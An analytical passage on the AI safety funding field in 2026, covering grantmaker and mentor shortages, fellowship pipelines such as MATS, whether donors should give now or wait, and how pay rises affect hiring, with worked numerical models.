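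Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it would keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. But it was on track to nearly triple its AI commitments in a year. If the number of experienced people grew by 25%, that growth in funding would reduce the value of its last dollar to a little over half its previous level, according to the production function. The fall would be smaller if the supply of good projects grew faster than the workforce. Outsiders cannot check the actual change because Coefficient Giving does not publish a figure for its funding bar.

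Secrecy also hurts other donors. When Karnofsky described the tiers in 2023, one commenter asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full list, so that founders could plan better projects and other donors could fill the gaps. Another replied that readers would take a grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation. Several grantees offered to have their own tiers made public, but Karnofsky explained that he had given little detail because the bar was defined by comparison with particular grants and would mean little to anyone who did not know them.

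### Why one field has several bars

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that the organisation can usually offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If all money were interchangeable, a large funder would close this gap by moving money to the best unfunded projects until marginal grants across the field were about equally valuable.

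Part of the gap exists because Good Ventures declines some projects that its advisers consider outstanding. Some conservative groups working on AI policy, for example, may not suit it. Other groups need a different donor for political reasons, since a right-of-centre group gains credibility from right-of-centre funders and a group working on European policy gains it from European ones. Coefficient Giving also admits to blind spots, such as being slow to expand technical safety funding when AI progress made that work more valuable.

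Many grantees also want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their income, so an outside dollar can bring in roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. That matching dollar would otherwise have funded something else, so the value of the alternative has to be subtracted. If Good Ventures' last dollar has a value of 1 and the matched project produces v per dollar, a fully matched outside dollar adds 2v − 1. If the project is only as good as Good Ventures' last grant, v is 1 and the match adds nothing. To reach the claimed range of 2 to 5, v has to be between 1.5 and 3.

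Coefficient Giving's further reason is that the whole field is underfunded. It estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. Underfunding may be a good reason to give to AI safety, but it can't explain the gap, because it raises the value of Good Ventures' last dollar too. Coefficient Giving also didn't publish the calculation behind its estimate, and it was looking for donors willing to give at least $250,000 a year. The political and matching reasons are specific enough to make some gap credible, but not to show how large it is.

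Because funding bars are unequal, how much money the field can absorb depends on who gives it. A billion dollars from many kinds of donors can reach projects that another billion from Good Ventures could not. Lab-derived money would fill only some of these gaps, because it does not give a European policy group a European funder, and groups that monitor AI companies may have to refuse it. As new donors fund the best neglected projects, the multiple of 2 to 5 should shrink, unless Good Ventures' marginal grants get worse at the same time.

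### Giving before the new money arrives

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, director of the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, argued that donors should give before Anthropic's staff do. Transformer credits his post with starting a wider discussion among effective altruists. Kaufman assumed that many employees sympathetic to effective altruism would soon be able to give away large sums, possibly billions, and that they would support many of the projects he cares about. From his experience of running a programme, he added that organisations need time to expand, so capacity would limit them more than money once the donations came. A dollar given beforehand would therefore do more good, particularly if it helped an organisation prepare to grow.

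His example is a charity that expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9%, but next year's by only 1%. Under logarithmic returns, it does almost nine times as much good this year. Under the production function, it does about 4.6 times as much good this year if the staff stays the same, and about twice as much if the charity triples its experienced staff by next year. The money does more good this year in all three cases, but how much more depends on how fast the charity can grow.

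A prediction market at the time put the median date of Anthropic's listing in June 2027. The listing came seven months earlier, but most employees still have to wait until spring 2027. Philanthropic funding for AI safety more than tripled in 2026 anyway, mainly because existing funders expanded, some of them to prepare for the new donors. Under the production function, such growth halves the value of the last dollar if the number of people rises by 25%. By that measure, donors who gave in late 2025 were right to hurry, though most of the new money came from a different source than Kaufman expected.

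His argument is weaker for causes that the new donors will avoid. According to Transformer, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, is unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic stock. If so, a dollar given to PauseAI will do about as much good in 2028 as it does now, and his argument gives its supporters no reason to hurry. Donors equally happy to fund laboratory research and campaigns could fund the research first and keep some money for the campaigns.

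The events of 2022 are the best argument for holding reserves. A donor who reasoned like Kaufman early that year would have expected FTX's money to flood the field and given everything at once. By late 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was turning away strong applicants, and a dollar saved from early 2022 would have funded better work than the average borderline grant made then. Anthropic's wealth is more secure than FTX's was because it rests on a product with real revenue. Kaufman also pointed out that donations of legitimately earned shares couldn't be clawed back the way FTX grants were. But share prices can still fall, and employees can change their minds about donating.

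Whether to give now or wait depends on how likely these risks are. Suppose a dollar given today is worth 1, while a dollar saved until next year will be worth 0.2 if the windfall arrives, 2 if funding collapses, and 1 if neither happens. With a 50% chance of the windfall and a 20% chance of a collapse, the saved dollar is worth 0.8 on average, so giving now is better. If each has a 30% chance, the saved dollar is worth 1.06 and waiting is slightly better, even before any investment return.

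Karnofsky's case for saving and Kaufman's case for hurrying thus depend on whether money or good opportunities will grow faster. In 2016, Karnofsky had seen few good ways to spend money on AI risk but thought that billions of dollars' worth might appear. In 2023, he still planned on the assumption that opportunities would grow faster than capital for a few years. Kaufman expected the reverse, and the size of the pledges now supports his view. Organizations that receive donations can also hold reserves. The Long-Term Future Fund generally does not save windfalls for later years, partly because individuals and large foundations can invest money better. But a research group with two years of salaries in the bank is protected against a fall in donations while it expands.

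### If powerful AI is near

Short timelines give donors a reason to hurry even if no new money comes. Coefficient Giving argues that AI may transform the world within the next few years, and has set up a team to work out what to do in that case. It also thinks most of its work would still be worth doing if the change takes much longer.

As a harsh assumption, suppose that powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year and that safety grants made afterwards do no good. A dollar saved and invested at 5% then has an expected value of 1.05 × 0.8 = 84 cents after one year and 42 cents after five. Saving is worse than granting now if the yearly chance exceeds about 4.8% and later grants would do no more good per dollar than today's.

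Later grants may well be better, since researchers will be able to study the more dangerous systems directly instead of guessing at their behaviour. This is a reason to keep some money for the final years. But last-minute funding can't give a trained team two years of experience, so the case for early funding is strongest for training and new organisations.

Short timelines also reduce how much the field can absorb at a given bar. A funder with five years left would want to spend about 23% of its capital a year, as calculated earlier, but people who start training now would contribute for only part of that time. If the funder moved up to that rate from the 20-year rate and the number of experienced people stayed the same, its last dollar would be worth a little under half as much as before, according to the production function. Such a funder should accept a lower bar, because money left over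 after powerful AI arrives may be worth nothing.

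## The shortage of people who choose and design grants

Coefficient Giving says it has too few grantmakers for the money it already advises on. If that is right, much of a surge in lab-derived money would go unspent until funders had hired and trained more grantmakers. Critics within the field reply that the shortage is exaggerated or that funders created it.

### From judging applications to starting organisations

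The most familiar part of the job is judging applications. An applicant sends a plan and a budget, and the grantmaker asks questions, checks with people who know the work and writes a recommendation for whoever approves grants. A funder can also publish a request for proposals to attract applications on a particular subject. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), for instance, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million, and Astralis aimed to decide within eight weeks.

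Grantmakers often reshape an application before they approve it. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) describes an example from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. Jason Gross had asked for $10,000 of computing power for one experiment. Mendel urged him to plan something bigger, and after several conversations gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt an ambitious project in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. The two later founded a start-up, Theorem, and say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant.

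Renewing a past grant can be quick, since the funder already knows the group. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who commented on *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said some renewals are worth more time, because a grantmaker can help with important hires or encourage a group to expand. One of her colleagues had worked with Heron AI Security on a list of pressing problems in information security, and Heron then built new programmes around the list.

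In active grantmaking, the funder starts without an applicant. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes three steps in his post: find an important gap in the field, recruit a strong founder to fill it, and help the founder start quickly. In Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation*, designing projects and headhunting are expected to take up most of the hire's time. According to Muehlhauser, active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications or renewals, and Coefficient Giving closed a request for proposals to make time for it.

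Suppose a renewal takes a grantmaker two weeks, starting a new organisation takes twelve, and each ends in a $5 million grant. These numbers are invented but plausible. In a 40-week working year, a grantmaker who handled only renewals would give out $100 million. One who only started new organisations would give out about $17 million, though that money might do more good if nobody else would have started those organisations.

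### How many grantmakers there are

Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. His estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in similar positions.

The August entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to 109 staff at 11 funders, including 70 at Coefficient Giving and 13 at Longview Philanthropy. This total is higher than Hazell's but compatible with it, because the bulletin counts everyone at these funders who focuses on AI safety grants, including people who do not investigate them.

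This year's philanthropic total of about $1.8 billion, divided among 30 to 60 grantmakers, comes to between $30 million and $60 million each. Last year's total of $0.55 billion, divided among the same number, comes to $9 million to $18 million each. Unless the number of grantmakers has grown a great deal, each now has to place about three times as much money. The OpenAI Foundation is the extreme case, with an expected $250 million and two staff listed in the digest.

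### The evidence from Coefficient Giving

Mendel reports that the technical safety team tripled its headcount in a year while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. At the end of that period, it had three people investigating grants. The team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same, so that it had roughly tripled its spending on the best projects as well as on those near the funding bar.

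This result would be remarkable, because in the production function used earlier, tripling the money with the same number of experienced people cuts the value of the last dollar by more than half. For returns to stay constant, good projects must have multiplied as fast as the money. One of Mendel's colleagues offered the explanation that each new grantmaker takes charge of an area the team had neglected. The colleague thought that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

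But the episode does not show how much of the growth came from hiring. Better AI models made experimental safety research easier that year, so more good proposals would probably have arrived anyway. A funder that decides to spend more also tends to hire more, so staff and grants would rise together even if a lack of staff had never limited grantmaking. The team was also judging its own grants, many of them only months old. An outside comparison of the 2024 and 2025 grants, made a few years later, would be much better evidence.

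Muehlhauser wrote in his post that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. In announcing the same hiring round, Coefficient Giving put the average at $10 million or more a year per grantmaker, though it said many move over $50 million in their first year. Both texts were meant to attract applicants.

A grantmaker also adds less value than the full amount they move. Muehlhauser says that without the extra hire, the funds would usually sit in an account for another year, so the hire gets $30 million spent a year sooner. Under the earlier assumptions about powerful AI, each dollar loses 16 cents of its value if it is spent a year later, which makes the hire worth about $4.8 million. That is still 15 times the highest salary in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks* (2026), $319,500.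 The hire is worth more if the backlog never clears, because the money would otherwise wait year after year.

### Objections to the shortage

Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, compared about 1,400 people working on AI safety with about 50 grantmakers, a ratio of 28 to one. If the average organisation has roughly ten people, each grantmaker would have only about three organisations to handle, and many people in the field work for companies or governments and need no grants. Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, replied that 1,400 was too low and that the comparison should count everyone who could work in the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch answered that many people would include nearly all of humanity in that group. He added that unspent money might just as well be a reason for grantmakers to do the work themselves.

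Abramovitch is probably right that there are enough grantmakers to keep the field at its present size. The digest lists 226 public grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, about three for each of its 70 present staff, although some of them joined later and some do other work. Manifund, an open funding platform, made 234 grants that year with one staff member. Its grants averaged only about $26,000, and it lets outside regrantors make their own choices. Still, the comparison suggests that a large funder could process many more grants if it kept them small and did little investigation. The case for hiring more grantmakers therefore depends mostly on the work they would do beyond processing grants.

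The blogger Scott Alexander named five groups that could each use another $10 million, and another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, mostly within the past year. Alexander also asked about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to recommend grants worth millions of dollars. If these people choose well, he argued, Coefficient Giving should be able to hire people the same way, and if they choose badly, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop doing so.

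Muehlhauser replied that the part-timers almost always evaluate applications they receive, while most of the new staff time on his team would go to strategy and active grantmaking. He was happy to fund many of the same groups, but had information about some others that made him doubt them. One reader suggested that he share this information with the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

If the part-timers succeed, it may be partly because of full-time grantmakers. Recommending more money for a group that a large funder has already investigated and supported is easier than judging an unknown one. But Alexander's example shows that established groups can get more money without waiting for Coefficient Giving to hire. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million through 89 grants in 2025, and Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors can defer to evaluators, has since completed its first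 round.

Funders could also spend less time investigating each grant, as Coefficient Giving has begun to do. But in September 2026, it named staff time as the main thing preventing it from increasing its impact. Shorter investigations save time on applications and renewals, but they do little to speed up the search for a founder. They also don't reduce the legal and administrative work, which one commenter said grows with the number of grants, regardless of their size.

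So the dispute is about whether active grantmaking works. Aaron Scher argued that when money is plentiful and strong applicants are few, funders need good evidence that they can create new applicants before they hire people to do it. He had seen no such evidence and expected the work to be hard, because building up a field usually is. Another commenter, Buhl, had worked on starting organisations and thought it was usually better to found one yourself than to get others to found two, because a vision is hard to pass on and anyone able to carry it out is probably busy with something just as good.

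Muehlhauser says his team has had strong success with active grantmaking. The known results include some impressive organisations, but funders have a reason to talk about those and leave out the failures. The largest recent bet is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and it is too early to judge how that will turn out. Coefficient Giving could answer much of Scher's objection by listing every organisation it has tried to start in the past few years and what became of each.

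### Staffing a budget of $8 billion

The number of grantmakers a surge would need depends on how much money each can grant. The table uses Coefficient Giving's stated average of $10 million as the low figure, along with Muehlhauser's two figures for a new hire.

| New money per year | $10 million each | $30 million each | $100 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 | 33 | 10 |
| $2 billion | 200 | 67 | 20 |
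| $8 billion | 800 | about 270 | 80 |

The field would need these people in addition to its existing grantmakers, who are busy with this year's $1.8 billion. If there are 50 grantmakers now and each new one placed $30 million, the field would need about 320 in all to place another $8 billion. By Hazell's rough count, Coefficient Giving's programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or around 30% a year. At that rate, the field would reach 320 grantmakers in about seven years. If each new grantmaker placed $100 million, the field would need 130 in all, which would take about three and a half years. If every funder tripled its staff each year, as the technical team did, the field would reach 320 in less than two years, but that team grew from a very small base.

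The right-hand column of the table requires large grants. Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025. At that size, a grantmaker would need to make more than one grant a week to move $100 million a year. At $20 million each, five would be enough. Coefficient Giving has been making larger grants, and most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million date from this year. The Resolution grant was larger than the technical team's total grantmaking in 2025.

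A few hundred million dollars can go out this way with hardly any new staff. But to absorb $8 billion a year through renewals, existing groups would have to take in more than five times their present philanthropic income. Most couldn't use that much, so a good part of the money would have to go to organisations that don't exist yet, which take the most staff time. In the invented example above, a grantmaker who only started organisations placed $17 million a year. Placing all $8 billion that way would require 480 such grantmakers.

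### Why hiring is slow

For its May 2026 round, Coefficient Giving sought more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists for its work on AI and biosecurity. It received more than 1,500 applications, or as many as 150 for each job, according to a rejection email that a commenter on Muehlhauser's post published a month after the extended deadline. The funder had earlier complained of too few applications. Several commenters were angry, and one accused organisations in the field of trying to look selective by encouraging people to apply for jobs they had no chance of getting.

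The number of applicants is a poor guide to how many could do the job. According to the email, successful candidates had real prior contact with AI safety, biosecurity or a similar field and proposed projects that were important and neglected. Mendel adds that the technical team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most such people would rather stay in research. When Coefficient Giving offered Mendel the job, no other candidates remained.

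However, Coefficient Giving chooses how high to set its hiring bar. Asked why it did not offer unfilled jobs to the next-best candidates, Muehlhauser gave managers' limited time as one reason. Hiring a weak candidate who needs twice the supervision of a strong one can do more harm than good if a strong candidate would otherwise get that supervision. But Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people than it planned, so its managers should have some of the time they set aside for new hires left over. A commenter suggested that it hire more managers. Coefficient Giving has described leadership capacity as an increasingly important constraint and has recruited senior generalists to relieve it. One of them, Ben Bateman, became the technical team's chief of staff in May.

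Grantmaking judgement is also slow to test. A laboratory can review a new researcher's paper before publishing it, but a grant may take years to succeed or fail, and by then the grantmaker may have awarded $100 million. Mendel defends the high bar, arguing that lowering it a lot would do diffuse long-term harm, but concedes that this may be the wrong trade-off. Peter Slattery, another commenter, proposed a cheaper test in which people would start with very small grants or part-time work, and funders would give larger budgets to those who chose well. Small grants would give some evidence of a person's judgement, but not of their ability to persuade a founder to leave a good job.

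New grantmakers often come from the organisations that the field needs more of. Erin Robertson, who joined the technical team in May, had founded Arcadia Impact, a charity that brings people into AI safety, and seen it grow from two employees to more than 20. Ben Goldhaber, who arrived in April to work on the governance of AI companies, had helped start new organisations at the Future of Life Foundation. Caleb Watney, the new head of public policy, co-founded the Institute for Progress. With each hire, the field loses whatever that person would otherwise have built, which may be a lot when founders are scarce too. Grantmakers also leave. Ajeya Cotra, who led the technical programme in 2024, now studies the risks of losing control of AI at METR, and Hazell went to Astralis, another funder.

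Coefficient Giving has announced several senior hires in its monthly updates since its May hiring round, but has not said how many people it hired in that round. By August it was also hiring recruiters, including headhunting specialists. Someone who starts as a grantmaker in January will have only a few months to learn the job before the first wave of new money, when many Anthropic employees can sell or give away most of their shares. Donor-advised funds can hold the money in the meantime, but this delays grants.

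Funders could hire grantmakers before the money arrives, at the risk that it never does. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One said that Claude had estimated 10% and that they would have guessed higher. At the top of the advertised pay range, 270 grantmakers would cost about $86 million a year in salaries, roughly 1% of an $8 billion budget. A funder could afford that in case the money arrives. A crash would do more harm to people who had left research or policy for jobs that then disappeared.

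### Whether AI can do part of the work

Funders may need fewer grantmakers if AI tools make each one faster. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes several tools at Coefficient Giving. One gathers information about a proposed grant, drafts the write-up and helps the grantmaker prepare for a team leader's review. Another turns a grant idea into a rough estimate of its cost-effectiveness, which a person has to check. A biosecurity researcher who directs many AI agents at once reports working five to ten times as fast.

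That speed-up applies to research, which is only part of a grantmaker's job. Suppose gathering information and drafting take 40% of the time, and AI makes them five times as fast. The whole job then takes 68% as long, so each grantmaker can do about one and a half times as much, and about 180 could do the work of the 270 in the table. Even if those tasks took no time, output would rise by only two thirds, because conversations with applicants and the search for founders would take as long as before. Webster also warns that AI can make people feel faster when they are only producing more text.

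Some funders hope that AI will help them judge applications too. Wagh and Hanna's *The Future of Grant-Making* describes how MIT Solve, Harvard Business School and two other universities studied ways for funders to evaluate a growing number of proposals. Automatic screening would be most useful to a funder with too many applications, and less useful to Coefficient Giving, which complains of too few good ones. Confidentiality also limits the use of AI, since references and private information about a group often determine whether it gets a grant. Coefficient Giving lets staff put sensitive data only into AI tools it has approved, and warns them that outsiders can trick such tools into leaking the data.

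In May 2026, Webster expected that within a year the funder would have AI agents with their own accounts, working like remote colleagues. These agents could follow up on existing grants and look for possible founders, which would give grantmakers more time to talk to founders.

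## The shortage of mentors, managers and experienced researchers

Even with enough grantmakers, the field needs people to do the work that grants fund. A research group with new money can advertise for junior staff immediately and will probably get hundreds of applications. Someone then has to help the new researchers choose problems, read their results and notice when an experiment isn't worth continuing. The people who can do this learned it years ago from their own supervisors. Donors can increase the number of trainees within months, but the number of supervisors in 2027 depends mostly on how many people the field trained in the early 2020s.

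### How a fellowship works

Many newcomers enter through fellowships, in which they spend a few months on a project under an experienced researcher. At MATS, a research training programme, applicants choose broad tracks such as empirical research, theory or policy, then apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. MATS's research managers also meet most fellows weekly to help with plans and stalled projects. After 10 to 12 weeks, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS (2026) reports that about 75% of them continue.

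MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors. A cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and this year MATS began moving to three cohorts a year. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives these figures for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36% |
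| Got an invitation to a test or interview | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, though some of them would have entered the field without the programme. MATS also reports that in a 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited it with improving their research or technical skills, while 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The respondents were probably mostly the more successful alumni. A better résumé or reference helps someone compete for a job but doesn't increase the number of jobs.

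### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, think tanks, government bodies and safety organisations. They said there were many talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost independently from the first day. They rely heavily on references from researchers they trust, because a bad hire would take up supervision time they can't spare.

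The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI systems take over routine work. For now, experienced engineers benefit more from AI coding tools than juniors do, because they notice poor designs that juniors tend to accept. AI may therefore make supervisors scarcer in the short term, even if it later makes them easier to replace.

Teichman summarised impressions and did not count how many interviewees held each view. MATS chose the organisations, and only a few of the interviews concerned policy work. Managers are more likely to blame a lack of supervisors than their own reluctance to take risks. But MATS is known for training junior researchers, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard they are to employ. The interviews are good evidence that managers think a lack of supervisors limits hiring, but weaker evidence that they are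 right. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but were limited by an internal cap on staff numbers.

### Shortages in different kinds of work

Kairos and Constellation, which run training programmes for the field, counted more than 20 research fellowships in spring 2026 and expected them to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows this year. They found only about seven programmes for other roles, with around 300 fellows.

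The research programmes are large compared with the job market. If dedicated AI safety organisations have about 1,400 staff and grow by 25% a year, they add roughly 350 jobs annually, or one for every six or seven fellows. Fellows' real odds of finding work are better, because some people attend several fellowships in a row and others go into companies, universities or government. Still, most fellows can't expect a job at a dedicated safety organisation.

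Fellowships can grow faster than permanent jobs because they need much less supervision. A junior employee needs guidance for years. If 2,500 fellows each had three hours a week with a mentor for 12 weeks, mentoring would take 90,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Funders can also afford more fellowships. MATS now offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing power. At those rates, 2,500 fellows would cost $108 million before housing and staff, about 6% of this year's philanthropic spending on AI safety.

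Technical research is shortest of people who can choose a research direction and supervise others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, singles out research managers as particularly hard to find. These managers don't have to be outstanding researchers, so some people who now compete for research jobs might do more good in management.

Policy organisations need people who know how governments work and can explain technical subjects to officials. Much of this knowledge comes only from working in government. Jobs may also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or residence in Washington or Brussels, so a good candidate for one may be ineligible for another. The review estimates that 15 to 20 fellowships prepare several hundred people a year for policy work. Its most detailed public source on what employers want dates from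 2023, so any claim about the size of the shortage is uncertain.

Security specialists protect AI models and computer systems from theft and attack. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for security skills, according to an analysis that the review cites, yet few programmes teach them. The AI safety field can recruit from the large security profession outside it, but the companies building AI models want the same people and can pay them more.

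The imbalance is most striking in operations. Kairos and Constellation report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but only between zero and five qualified applicants. In their view, outsiders can do finance, legal and personnel work well, but managing programmes and people requires a good understanding of the field. They add that most available candidates for senior posts are either experienced but don't share the organisation's aims, or committed but have little experience. One unfilled post can hold up several others, since a group may need a head of operations before it can hire more researchers.

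Kairos and Constellation conclude that a shortage of people for these general roles is what most limits the field. They were also advertising a new programme to train such people. Their comparison of fellowships doesn't establish their conclusion, because research and non-research work have roughly the same number of training places per person, given their estimate that a few thousand people do research and a few hundred do non-research work. The low number of qualified applicants is better evidence, though it comes from experience and anecdotes and depends on what "qualified" means.

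### How fast the number of mentors can grow

A simple model shows why the supply of mentors responds slowly to money. Suppose each mentor trains two fellows a year, 15% of fellows become mentors four years after they start, and no mentor ever leaves. If m(t) is the number of mentors in year t, then

m(t+1) = m(t) + 0.3 × m(t−3)

If the number of mentors grows by the same factor g every year, dividing both sides by m(t−3) gives g⁴ = g³ + 0.3, which has no term for funding. The solution is g ≈ 1.18, so the number grows by about 18% a year and doubles in a little over four years.

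If the field's total staff kept growing by 25% a year, each mentor would have a quarter more people to look after by 2030. To absorb a $5 billion budget at the present funding bar, the field would need 2.8 times as many experienced people, according to the production function used earlier. That would take about six years if their number grew by 18% a year, instead of four and a half at 25%.

In the first years of a surge, the delay matters more than the growth rate. In this model, everyone who becomes a mentor between 2027 and 2030 started training between 2023 and 2026, so a fellowship that doubles its intake in 2027 produces no additional mentors until 2031.

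Donors can still change the assumptions. The table starts with 100 mentors in 2026, after several years of 18% growth, and each remedy begins in 2027. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Remedy | Change in the model | Mentors in 2030 | Mentors in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 195 | 380 |
| Better pay for mentoring | 20 researchers already in the field start mentoring in 2027 | 215 | 424 |
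| Research managers | Each mentor trains three fellows a year instead of two | 195 | 473 |
| Senior hires from other fields | 10 more mentors join each year | 235 | 490 |
| Teaching relief for academics | A fifth of mentors train three fellows a year instead of two | 195 | 399 |

Senior hires help most before 2030 because they are already trained. Research managers and teaching relief allow more fellows to start in 2027, but those fellows need four years to become mentors. The whole gain from taking on more fellows would disappear if mentors with three fellows gave each less attention and only 10% of fellows later became mentors, instead of 15%.

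Better pay could also persuade mentors to stay. If 10% of them stopped mentoring each year, growth would fall from 18% to about 12%, and doubling would take more than six years.

Mentors can be recruited much faster than they can be trained. MATS went from 7 mentors to about 100 in four years, an increase of 94% a year. Most of the mentors must have come from outside the programme, since it had only 31 fellows in summer 2022. But recruiting a researcher from an AI company to mentor for a few hours a week is much easier than hiring that person to run a team, and the supply of established safety researchers who don't yet mentor will eventually run out.

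### Whether jobs are scarcer than people

Many rejected applicants draw a different conclusion from the same job market. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations with money leave so many strong candidates without work if the problems are urgent. He argued that technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic hired quickly and trained people who were not a perfect fit. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more people. Nick answered that donors should then pay for more managers and training.

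According to that answer, the shortage of supervisors is real but money can fix it. The comparison with technology companies is weaker. Another participant pointed out that Google had almost 50,000 staff in 2013, and a company that size can withstand more hiring mistakes than a small charity.

Vacancy figures support part of Nick's complaint. In June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight safety organisations. Only 6% were accessible to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. However, a count on a single day exaggerates the share of jobs that are hard to fill. If an organisation hires equal numbers of junior and senior staff, but junior jobs stay open for one month and senior jobs for six, a snapshot will show six times as many senior vacancies. The count also misses jobs that organisations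 fill without advertising.

Selection data from MATS give the objection more support. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 63 applicants who ended up on the waiting list, half the number who received offers. Selection is also unreliable. In three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, according to MATS (2026). Therefore, some people just below the cut-off would probably have done better than some who got in.

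At MATS, scores on a standard coding test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors later rated them. The test could still identify weak candidates in the full applicant pool. Applicants admitted despite low scores probably had other strengths, which could hide the test's value when only fellows are compared. MATS can't check this with its data because it has no mentor ratings for the people it rejected.

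The expansion of the Pivotal fellowship also suggests that good applicants are being turned away. It grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and a participant in the discussion of *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that the standard of the last person admitted had stayed about the same. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Either too few applicants to those programmes are good enough, or the selectors are too strict.

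Among operations jobs, the objection is strongest for those where employers insist on experience within the field. The review claimed that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders exist outside AI safety and effective altruism. A commenter replied that the environmental, labour and public health movements employ tens of thousands of people who build organisations and recruit supporters. These people would need to learn about AI, but they already know how to manage staff and volunteers. If they can learn the subject within a few months, organisations are causing part of the shortage by not recruiting from these movements.

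### Data that could settle the dispute

The best test would be to admit some rejected applicants at random. MATS could admit 30 people from its waiting list by lottery and ask mentors to rate all fellows without knowing who had come in this way. If the 30 did as well as the others, the number of places would be the limit. If they did clearly worse, MATS would have good reason to keep its standard. With about 120 regular fellows for comparison, one cohort would reveal only a fairly large difference, but three cohorts a year would soon provide a bigger sample. MATS would also have to find mentors for the additional fellows and should record whether their supervision suffered.

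Following rejected applicants for two or three years would be cheaper but less conclusive. If some went on to do good safety work elsewhere, that would show that the selectors had missed capable people. But for those who left the field, it would be unclear whether they lacked ability or just needed the money, training and contacts that a fellowship provides.

Employers could publish how many applicants passed the work test for each unfilled vacancy, and whether they rejected applicants for lack of skill, money or a supervisor. They could also check whether the runners-up later did similar jobs well. A comment on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* suggests that organisations share hiring rounds for common roles, as some industries do, which would make these records easier to compare. Operations jobs would be a good place to start, because a few groups could hire experienced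 managers with no background in AI safety and compare them after a year with managers from inside the field.

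## Rising salaries and grant sizes

Funders could try to relieve the shortages of mentors, managers and grantmakers by offering higher pay. The number of people this would add depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which the number of qualified people willing to do a job rises when pay goes up by 1%. When a job requires years of training, the elasticity is low at first, so extra money mostly raises pay rather than the number of people doing the job.

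Suppose the supply elasticity is 0.5 and a field employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each. If the field raises pay by 50%, the number of researchers grows by about 22% (1.5^0.5 ≈ 1.22). The wage bill grows by about 84%, from $20 million to nearly $37 million. Of the extra money, $10 million goes to the 100 researchers already in the field. Each newcomer earns $300,000 but costs the field about $750,000, because the existing researchers' pay rose too.

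The calculation also works in reverse. If spending on wages grows by a factor k and the elasticity is ε, pay grows by k^(1/(1+ε)) and the number of people by k^(ε/(1+ε)). Tripling the spending on wages then has these effects:

| Supply elasticity | Number of people | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | × 2.7 |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 2.1 |
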